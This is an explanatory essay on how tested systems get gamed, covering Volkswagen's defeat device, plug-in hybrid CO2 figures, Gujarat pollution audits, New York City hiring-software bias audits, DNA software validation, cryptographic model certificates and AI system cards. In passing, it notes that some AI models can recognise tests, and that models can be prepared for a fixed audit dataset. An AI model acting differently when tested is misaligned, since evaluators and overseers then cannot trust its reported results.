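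The test schedule is public, so manufacturers know it before they design the car. In the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), the car stands still for nearly a quarter of the time, so a system that switches off the engine at a standstill saves more fuel in the test than it does for someone who mostly drives on motorways. The cycle never exceeds 120 km/h, and the air conditioning stays off. A manufacturer can legally improve its official figures by working on gentle, low-speed driving and neglecting everything else.

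The best evidence that manufacturers did this comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation that compared official fuel consumption with what drivers actually used. For cars introduced after 2009, the gap grew by an average of 60% with every new generation or major facelift, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Gap between reported and actual fuel economy higher than ever before*. At that rate, a gap of 20% would become 32%. Drivers don't change their habits when a new model comes out, so ICCT concluded that manufacturers were increasingly designing cars for the test, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

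### Volkswagen on the road

In late 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) was looking for someone to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

In May 2014, Thompson, Carder and colleagues published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They had fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and driven them on highways, in cities and up a mountain in California. They had also driven one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. All three cars had certificates for the same American limit on nitrogen oxides, about 0.043 grams per kilometre. These pollutants damage the lungs and contribute to smog.

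The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit, depending on the route, and the second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third was at or below the limit everywhere except on the mountain, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

The two dirtier cars also went through FTP-75 at the California regulator's laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, about half and just over a third of the limit. The researchers had checked the cars for faults and found none. They had also done the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, since engines usually pollute more when cold.

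These results did not prove that anyone had cheated. The third car's result on the mountain suggests that hard driving alone can push emissions far above the limit, and the researchers drew conclusions only about the three cars they tested. But the second car met the limit at a steady speed on flat highway, so its equipment could work outside a laboratory.

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both of the dirtier cars were Volkswagens. The EPA and California's regulator investigated and demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained "defeat devices", according to Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device VW responds*. A defeat device is anything that bypasses or disables a required part of a car's emission controls.

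The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software detected when a car was being tested and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

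The laboratory readings were accurate, because the cars did emit that little on the rollers. A more careful technician or a more independent laboratory would have got the same result, as California's regulator did. The cars broke the law because they contained a defeat device, which a standard drive cycle could not reveal. When a system can recognise a test, as some AI models now can, a good result may show only how it behaves when tested.

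### Testing on the road

Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval process. Its members supplied most of the European data for ICCT (2014), a study of 15 diesel cars on 97 road trips. From September 2017, the EU required new models to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test.

A road test is harder to recognise and harder to design a car for than a laboratory test, because the route, traffic and weather vary. This variation also makes the results much less repeatable. On the trip to Seattle and back, the West Virginia researchers measured an average of 0.26 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the second car, with a standard deviation of 0.21. In the laboratory, the same car's standard deviation was 0.002. Because a car may fail a single road test only because of a steep hill, the EU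 allowed some leeway. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road and still pass.

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices from then on. The United States already had a good reputation for checking cars after approval. Uwe Tietge of ICCT, quoted in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), credited independent American tests of cars in use with keeping official fuel figures close to what drivers experienced. Yet the same system had missed Volkswagen's software since the 2009 model year, so its success in checking fuel consumption evidently did not extend to catching excess nitrogen oxides.

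### Fuel consumption and carbon dioxide

Fuel figures matter for the climate as well as drivers' budgets, because burning a litre of fuel produces a fixed amount of carbon dioxide (CO2). The EU sets each carmaker a target for its new cars' average CO2 emissions, calculated from the official figures.

Official CO2 figures became steadily less realistic under the NEDC. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the ICCT's latest study, estimates that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 than their official figures, and those registered in 2016 emitted 37% more. An earlier ICCT estimate (2016) was higher, at 42% for 2015, and implied that drivers had seen less than half of the official improvement since 2001.

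In 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with a longer and faster cycle, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Since 2021 new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel consumption and distance. Workshops read the meters during repairs and maintenance, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. The EU can then compare the official figures with fuel consumption over years of ordinary driving, whose conditions manufacturers cannot set in advance.

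| Cars | Source of real-world data | Year of registration | Excess over official CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and diesel, NEDC | Drivers' fuel logs | 2016 | 37% |
| Petrol and diesel, WLTP | Drivers' fuel logs | 2021–2023 | 11–12% |
| Petrol and diesel, WLTP | Fuel meters | 2021 | 18% |
| Petrol and diesel, WLTP | Fuel meters | 2023 | 19% |
| Plug-in hybrids, WLTP | Fuel meters | 2021 | 265% |
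| Plug-in hybrids, WLTP | Fuel meters | 2023 | 401% |

The petrol and diesel rows include hybrids that can't be plugged in. The drivers' logs come from Spritmonitor.de, a German website whose users are mostly private motorists. The new test removed about two-thirds of the gap measured from those logs. The meters show a larger gap, probably because they also cover company cars. They recorded data from nearly 8 million vehicles, but the 2023 sample covers only about 13% of that year's petrol and diesel cars, so its figure is less certain than the 2021 figure.

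A smaller gap doesn't mean the cars got cleaner. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of cars with an engine, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16%. Díaz and colleagues estimate that their real emissions fell by 1%. The EU's new cars as a whole emitted 15% less, but only because more of them were fully electric.

### Plug-in hybrids

In 2015 the ICCT predicted that the WLTP would roughly halve the gap but might contain new loopholes. The biggest loophole turned out to be how the test treats plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains.

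The laboratory measures the car's emissions in both modes. Regulators then have to guess how much of its driving owners will do on the battery. They call this share the utility factor, and use it to calculate the official figure:

official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 grams per kilometre in engine mode. *Good on Paper*, a pseudonymous blogger's analysis (LeRaffl, 2026), points out that the same car's official figure is 40 grams if the utility factor is 75% and 120 grams if it is 25%.

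In September, the European Environment Agency (2026) published the most recent data, which cover cars registered in 2024. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of these data by the campaign group T&E, reports that plug-in hybrids averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 grams in official tests. Conventional cars averaged 169 grams on the road.

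These three numbers give a rough idea of how wrong the guess is. If a plug-in hybrid emits 169 grams in engine mode and nothing in battery mode, the official figure implies that owners do 86% of their driving on electricity, and the real figure implies 14%. The true share is probably higher than 14%, because plug-in hybrids are heavy and their engines sometimes run in battery mode. But Díaz and colleagues identify overestimated electric driving as the main cause of the gap.

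The gap between real and official emissions keeps growing. In T&E's figures, real emissions rose by 5% from one year's newly registered cars to the next, from 138 to 145 grams, while the official figure fell from 28 to 24. Most of the increase in the ratio between them came from the fall in the official figure.

The EU had planned to correct the utility factor in two steps. The first took effect in 2025, but the ICCT says the figures are still inaccurate, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). The second was due for newly approved models on 29 November 2026. The day before, the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2030 for hybrids with a long electric range, Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. The Commission wanted "to maintain continuity and consistency" in the calculations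 and reduce paperwork for carmakers. LeRaffl says a committee will vote on the proposal on 8 December.

Carmakers have a strong financial interest in low official figures. By LeRaffl's account, a company that misses its CO2 target pays €95 per excess gram for every new car it registered that year, so each plug-in hybrid with an official figure of 24 grams can offset several cars with higher emissions. Volkswagen had to hide its software from regulators, but the error in the official figures for plug-in hybrids is public, and the EU still hasn't fixed it.

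### Factory audits in Gujarat

Environmental auditors in Gujarat were supposed to measure the right thing. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its audit firm. The auditors visited in three different seasons, sampled wastewater and chimney gases, and reported pollutant concentrations.

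The scheme's safeguards required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

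Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year randomised trial at all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 factories in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
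3. Staff from engineering colleges returned to take 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these repeat measurements were possible but not where or when they would happen.
4. In the second year, the researchers paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

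Towards the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some control factories, where the auditors had not been warned to expect them.

### Effects on the reports and the pollution

Audits of the control factories were very inaccurate. The legal limit for particles in chimney gases was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors reported 73% of these factories at between 75% and 100% of it. Repeat measurements put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors seem to have favoured numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. They even reported some very clean chimneys as dirtier than they were, perhaps because making up a passing number cost less than taking a measurement.

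Across all pollutants, about 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The four changes reduced this by about 80%.

We can use the trial's averages to estimate how strongly a passing report indicated compliance. In the control group, the repeat measurements put 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported about 85% within them. If the auditors passed every compliant reading, they must also have passed 65% of the readings over the limits. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.65, or about 1.5, so a pass was very weak evidence of compliance. For the reformed audits, the same calculation gives about 7. Both ratios are best cases, because they would be lower if auditors failed any compliant readings.

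Some audit firms worked for both groups of factories at the same time, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The reformed audits also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than the control group's. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

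The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The estimated effect depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

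The auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly for the day and switch them off afterwards, much as Volkswagen's software did. An honest auditor would then have reported an accurate but misleading number. Unlike random assignment and central payment, the repeat visits could expose this because they were unannounced.

### Which of the changes worked?

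Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a bundle, because 473 factories were too few to test each one separately. A regulator with a small budget therefore can't learn from the trial which change to adopt first, or whether any would work alone.

The researchers doubt that higher fees, repeat measurements or central payment would be enough alone. If auditors got higher fees but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and carry on inventing numbers. Repeat measurements would put some pressure on them, but as long as factories chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Central payment without random assignment would have the same problem. These arguments are sensible, but they are based on economic reasoning, not on results of the experiment.

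Payments for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so there is some direct evidence of their effect. Reported pollution had been falling at the factories with reformed audits, but when the payments began, it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that auditors became more honest, since the factories were probably getting cleaner at the time. However, the estimate assumes that nothing else affecting the reports changed at that moment for only one group.

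The repeat measurements may also have mattered, though the evidence for this is weaker. Near the end of the trial, auditors whose readings had recently been checked reported more accurately at the control factories, apparently because they realised that someone might check their readings there too.

The trial lasted only two years, and the engineering colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked. The regulator could close factories, so the same reforms may do less where nobody acts on the reports. Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, but they describe these figures as tentative and count only part of the cost of reducing pollution.

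### Who pays the auditor elsewhere

As far as Duflo and colleagues knew in 2013, audited companies hired their own auditors in every market, and no country had fundamentally changed this arrangement. After the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended forcing companies to rotate their auditors, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

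Credit ratings provide some evidence from outside India. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. One would expect this if fees influence ratings, but nobody assigned the agencies at random, so it's weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

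Reputation can also give auditors a reason to be accurate. A separate paper by the same researchers on the Gujarat market reports some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But most of the factories that chose their own auditor evidently preferred to pay less for a passing result.

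## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Like the factories in Gujarat, employers in New York City choose their own auditors. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and was the first government to require such audits of commercial software. Applicants want to know whether the software will treat them fairly for a particular job, but the auditor calculates how often it favoured men, women and members of each racial group, and may combine data from many jobs and several employers.

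The law does not require companies to prove that their hiring software is free of sex or race bias. *Artificially Inevitable* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026) reports that people commonly call it the "AI Bias Law", and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 news report that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

### What the law requires

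The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or rank candidates for a job or promotion, but only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the software's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight.

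An employer that is covered has three duties:

1. It makes sure that an independent auditor has examined the software in the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the software, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve or license auditors.
2. It publishes a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown.
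3. It tells candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. But the software doesn't have to pass the audit. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action when an audit suggests discrimination, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

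### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Selecting one fewer woman would put the ratio below that threshold. Local Law 144 sets no threshold of its own.

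When software scores candidates without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. In the city's example, an imaginary employer scores people for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men score above the median but only three of 12 Asian women do, so the women's rate is 0.33 times the men's. Under this law, the employer could publish that table and keep using the software.

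### What a good ratio can hide

Software that selected candidates by tossing a coin would have an impact ratio of about 1 if enough people applied. With 100 men and 100 women, chance alone would push the ratio below 0.8 about one time in nine. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen. The audit would correctly indicate that the software is unbiased, but an employer would be mistaken to treat the result as evidence that the software can judge candidates.

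An impact ratio of 1 can also hide bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group are qualified. The software selects the 50 qualified men, then picks 50 women at random. The ratio is 1, but every qualified man is selected while each qualified woman has a 50% chance. To detect this, the auditor would need to know which applicants were qualified, which is much harder to establish than their sex.

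For software that gives scores, the median causes another problem, because an employer with many applicants may interview only the top few. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scores belong to 16 men and four women. The published ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only those 20, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and want auditors to measure disparities at all score levels.

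### Pooling employers

The rules let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same software. This can reverse the result, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 0.75 for women |
| Employer B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.75 for women |
| Both together | 32 of 100 (32%) | 51 of 100 (51%) | 0.63 for men |

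The software disadvantages women at both employers, but the pooled figures in the bottom row, though correct, suggest that it disadvantages men. This is Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because most of the women applied to employer A, which selects most of its applicants, while most of the men applied to employer B, which rejects most of its applicants.

An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if it contributed its own data or has never used the software before. Under the city's guidance, the employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of job. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of software from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. In 62% of the audits they reviewed, the researchers couldn't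 identify which job the employer used the software for.

Pooling seems to hide bias in practice too. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. When the researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the software disadvantaged their group. The software would have advanced about 40,000 more of their applications if it had advanced them at the same rate as the most favoured group's.

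The overall figures showed little of this. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, gave the example of software that selects too many members of a group for warehouse work and too few for finance, which would seem fair overall despite being biased in both kinds of job. Some low ratios may be due to chance, particularly for positions that attracted few applicants from a group. But adverse impact is also judged one position at a time under American employment law, so an employer whose audit looks good when positions are pooled could still lose a discrimination case.

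### Invented scores and missing people

An auditor who doesn't have enough real records can use test data instead. The city chose not to set requirements for test data, "to allow for flexibility", so the auditor only has to explain where the data came from. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. That audit resembles the coin-tossing example, except that the real software may not choose at random. Another report used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

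Real records have gaps because many applicants don't state their race or sex and the rules forbid auditors to infer it. Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 83% lacked this information for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those without.

Missing data on even a few applicants can make the impact ratio uncertain. Suppose the software selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and there are 20 more applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 33%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60/120, or 50%. The women's impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00.

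Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is a worst case because it assumes that all the missing people belong to whichever group the researchers are examining. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

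Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. This exemption is defensible because a ratio based on a handful of people would be unreliable. The published summary must still give the number of applicants in the group, its selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for leaving out the ratio.

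Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to check for discrimination by age or disability, and almost none did. Disability would probably be hard to add because many applicants don't disclose it, but age should be easier. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled a case about hiring software that automatically rejected all older applicants. An audit of that software under Local Law 144 wouldn't have had to compare results by age.

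### How many employers complied?

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the published audits in autumn 2023, acting as job seekers and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

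The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have put the audit where the students couldn't find it. Others may have decided that the software influenced their decisions too little for the law to apply. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't cover them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is disobeying the law or exempt from it.

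For an applicant, then, a missing audit is almost no evidence of anything, because about 95% of employers had none.

The law also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue or prompt a federal investigation. The maximum fine for ignoring Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. The gap is what one would expect if employers mostly posted good results, although the auditors' impressions are a weak basis for comparison.

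In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, which runs to November 2024, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies' results are closer than this figure suggests, because a full audit reports 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of these. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of being below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

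### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective".

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies with published audits that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had already reviewed. The violations involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The department had found one problem, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Companies that have posted an audit are presumably more careful than most, so the rest may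 well be worse. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

The department mainly waited for complaints, and received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and found that most never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of the violation. Applicants also can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

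The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to looking for violations without a complaint, finding out why complaints were rare, or fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

*Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. The department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. Neither stricter enforcement nor the study would change what an auditor has to calculate.

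Illinois addresses discrimination by hiring software more directly. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to disclose when they use AI in such decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). New York City also bans discrimination, but under a separate law that a different agency enforces, so an employer can satisfy the department that checks for audits while breaking the law against discrimination.

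### Audit washing

Critics speak of "audit washing" when an audit lends credibility to a system that doesn't deserve it. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, see a particular risk of this when the developer hires the auditor, who may want to please its client. Local Law 144 allows this arrangement, since a vendor can commission an audit of its own software and give the audit to customers.

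Gerchick and colleagues found several claims that went far beyond the evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, came with a traffic-light dashboard that showed every result as green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

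The vendor presents the ratios as showing more than they measure, but this isn't false attestation if the published numbers are correct.

### The case for a narrow audit

Some auditors defend narrow criteria. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on their work at BABL AI, a firm that sells Local Law 144 audits. They argue that auditors need criteria they can check against evidence and that lead to a clear yes or no, as in financial auditing. Honest auditors who disagree about whether software is fair should still agree on whether an employer has calculated its impact ratios correctly. A narrow scope also makes it easier to compare auditors and notice the bad ones.

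Under their proposal, companies would usually test their own software and auditors would check the work, so that auditors would not have to judge their own tests. They concede that direct testing by auditors may protect better against rubber-stamping. They also want public criteria, published results, and training and accreditation for auditors. Local Law 144 partly provides the public criteria and published results, but not the training or accreditation.

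The law has other points in its favour. Researchers could find fault with 116 audits only because the law had led companies to publish them, and more than half of those audits contained at least one result that could cause an employer legal trouble. The law may also discourage some use of the software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City.

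This argument supports calculating something simple, but it doesn't justify pooling unrelated jobs. An impact ratio for one job is just as easy to check as a ratio for 50 jobs together. If a job attracted too few applicants for a reliable result, an auditor could combine it with similar jobs. Using the employer's actual cut-off score instead of the median would also be no less precise. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive of audits, a full explanation of how auditors combined the data, and a range for each ratio that allows for missing people.

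### DNA software and a vague standard

Local Law 144 gives auditors an exact formula for a narrow question. In American forensic laboratories, by contrast, the standard for probabilistic genotyping software has ambitious aims but vague requirements. This software interprets samples that may contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from a shoe. An analyst gives the program the sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The program then calculates a likelihood ratio, in this case how much more probable the DNA results would be if the suspect were a contributor than if they were not.

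A laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, partly to find its limits, such as the number of contributors it can handle or the amount of DNA it needs. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets out how to do this. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats these tests as audits and compares five publicly available reports with the standard.

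All five reports arguably complied with the standard, but they fell short of its aims. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to restrict their use of the software based on the failures they observed. The reports avoided calling errors failures and set no such restrictions. The standard was also meant to test the whole process, including the people who run the software, but the reports mostly covered the software alone. They also left out details that an outside expert would need to check their claims.

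Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, which leaves important terms undefined and often requires a laboratory only to "address" or "consider" something. A laboratory can do that with little or no testing.

The software's limits matter because courts use them to decide whether to admit its results. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, judges excluded the results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence. A judge who relies on compliance alone may assume that a laboratory has established the software's limits when it hasn't.

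The study shows that a laboratory can follow the standard and still not know when the software will be wrong. Its sample of five reports is small, and it doesn't show that the software gave a wrong answer in any case.

### Cryptographic certificates

Auditors often can't examine a model directly because the company wants to keep it secret. A zero-knowledge proof, a technique from cryptography, lets the company prove that a statement about the model is true without revealing anything else. For example, the company could prove that its model gets 95% of an auditor's test cases right, or that it treats two groups equally on those cases.

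However, the proof may cover only those test cases. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that most existing definitions of security for these schemes guarantee a model's behaviour only on one fixed audit dataset, not on new data from the same source. In one demonstration, a model had a mathematically correct certificate showing over 99% accuracy on the audit dataset, but it got less than 30% of fresh samples right.

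People who read a test score normally assume that the model will do about as well on similar cases it hasn't seen. That assumption is reasonable if the test cases are a random sample and the developer couldn't prepare the model for them. But a dishonest developer may have prepared the model for the test cases, as Volkswagen prepared its cars for a known drive cycle.

Luck and colleagues propose stricter definitions and a general protocol, which they prove meets those definitions. A certificate would then also have to cover new cases drawn from the same population as the test data. An employer would still need to ask whether next year's applicants will resemble the people in that data.

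## Model cards and system cards

New York's hiring law at least requires an outside auditor, even if the employer chooses and pays that auditor. For most AI models, the main public record of safety testing comes from the company that built the model. This document, called a model card or a system card, describes what the model is for, how the company tested it and where it fails.

A card is a disclosure, much like the security questionnaire that a small shop fills out about itself for its bank. Nobody outside the company has to vouch for it. But a buyer, journalist or regulator can easily take a card's existence as a sign that somebody has checked the model.

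### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format after researchers had found biases in software that companies were already selling. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. The documentation for such systems, if there was any, contained very little about such errors.

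A model card was supposed to be one or two pages long. Its nine sections covered the model's details, intended use, relevant factors (such as users' age or the lighting), metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Developers were to report results separately for each group of people and for combinations of groups. One example card described a smile detector. When it classified someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

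Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or accidental, and also recommended third-party audits.

Two pages are too few to describe a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Unlike a smile detector, which does one thing, a frontier model may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer by itself. The original template also had no dedicated section for safety tests, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out.

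OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, except that Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The card is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on it. The names aren't consistent across the industry. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that Google mostly publishes model cards, and that Meta had 22 system cards explaining, among other things, how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see.

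### What a reader can check in the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November and covers two models, Astra and Sol. It has sections on training, the models' use inside OpenAI, safeguards, and whether the models could help someone make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research.

A card's scope, meaning which models it covers, is the easiest thing for a reader to check. Scope matters because companies sell several versions of a model under similar names. OpenAI's card for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

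The test results are harder to check. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of three biology tests. In the first, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. No reader can rerun this test, but the secrecy is useful because the model can't have seen the answers during training.

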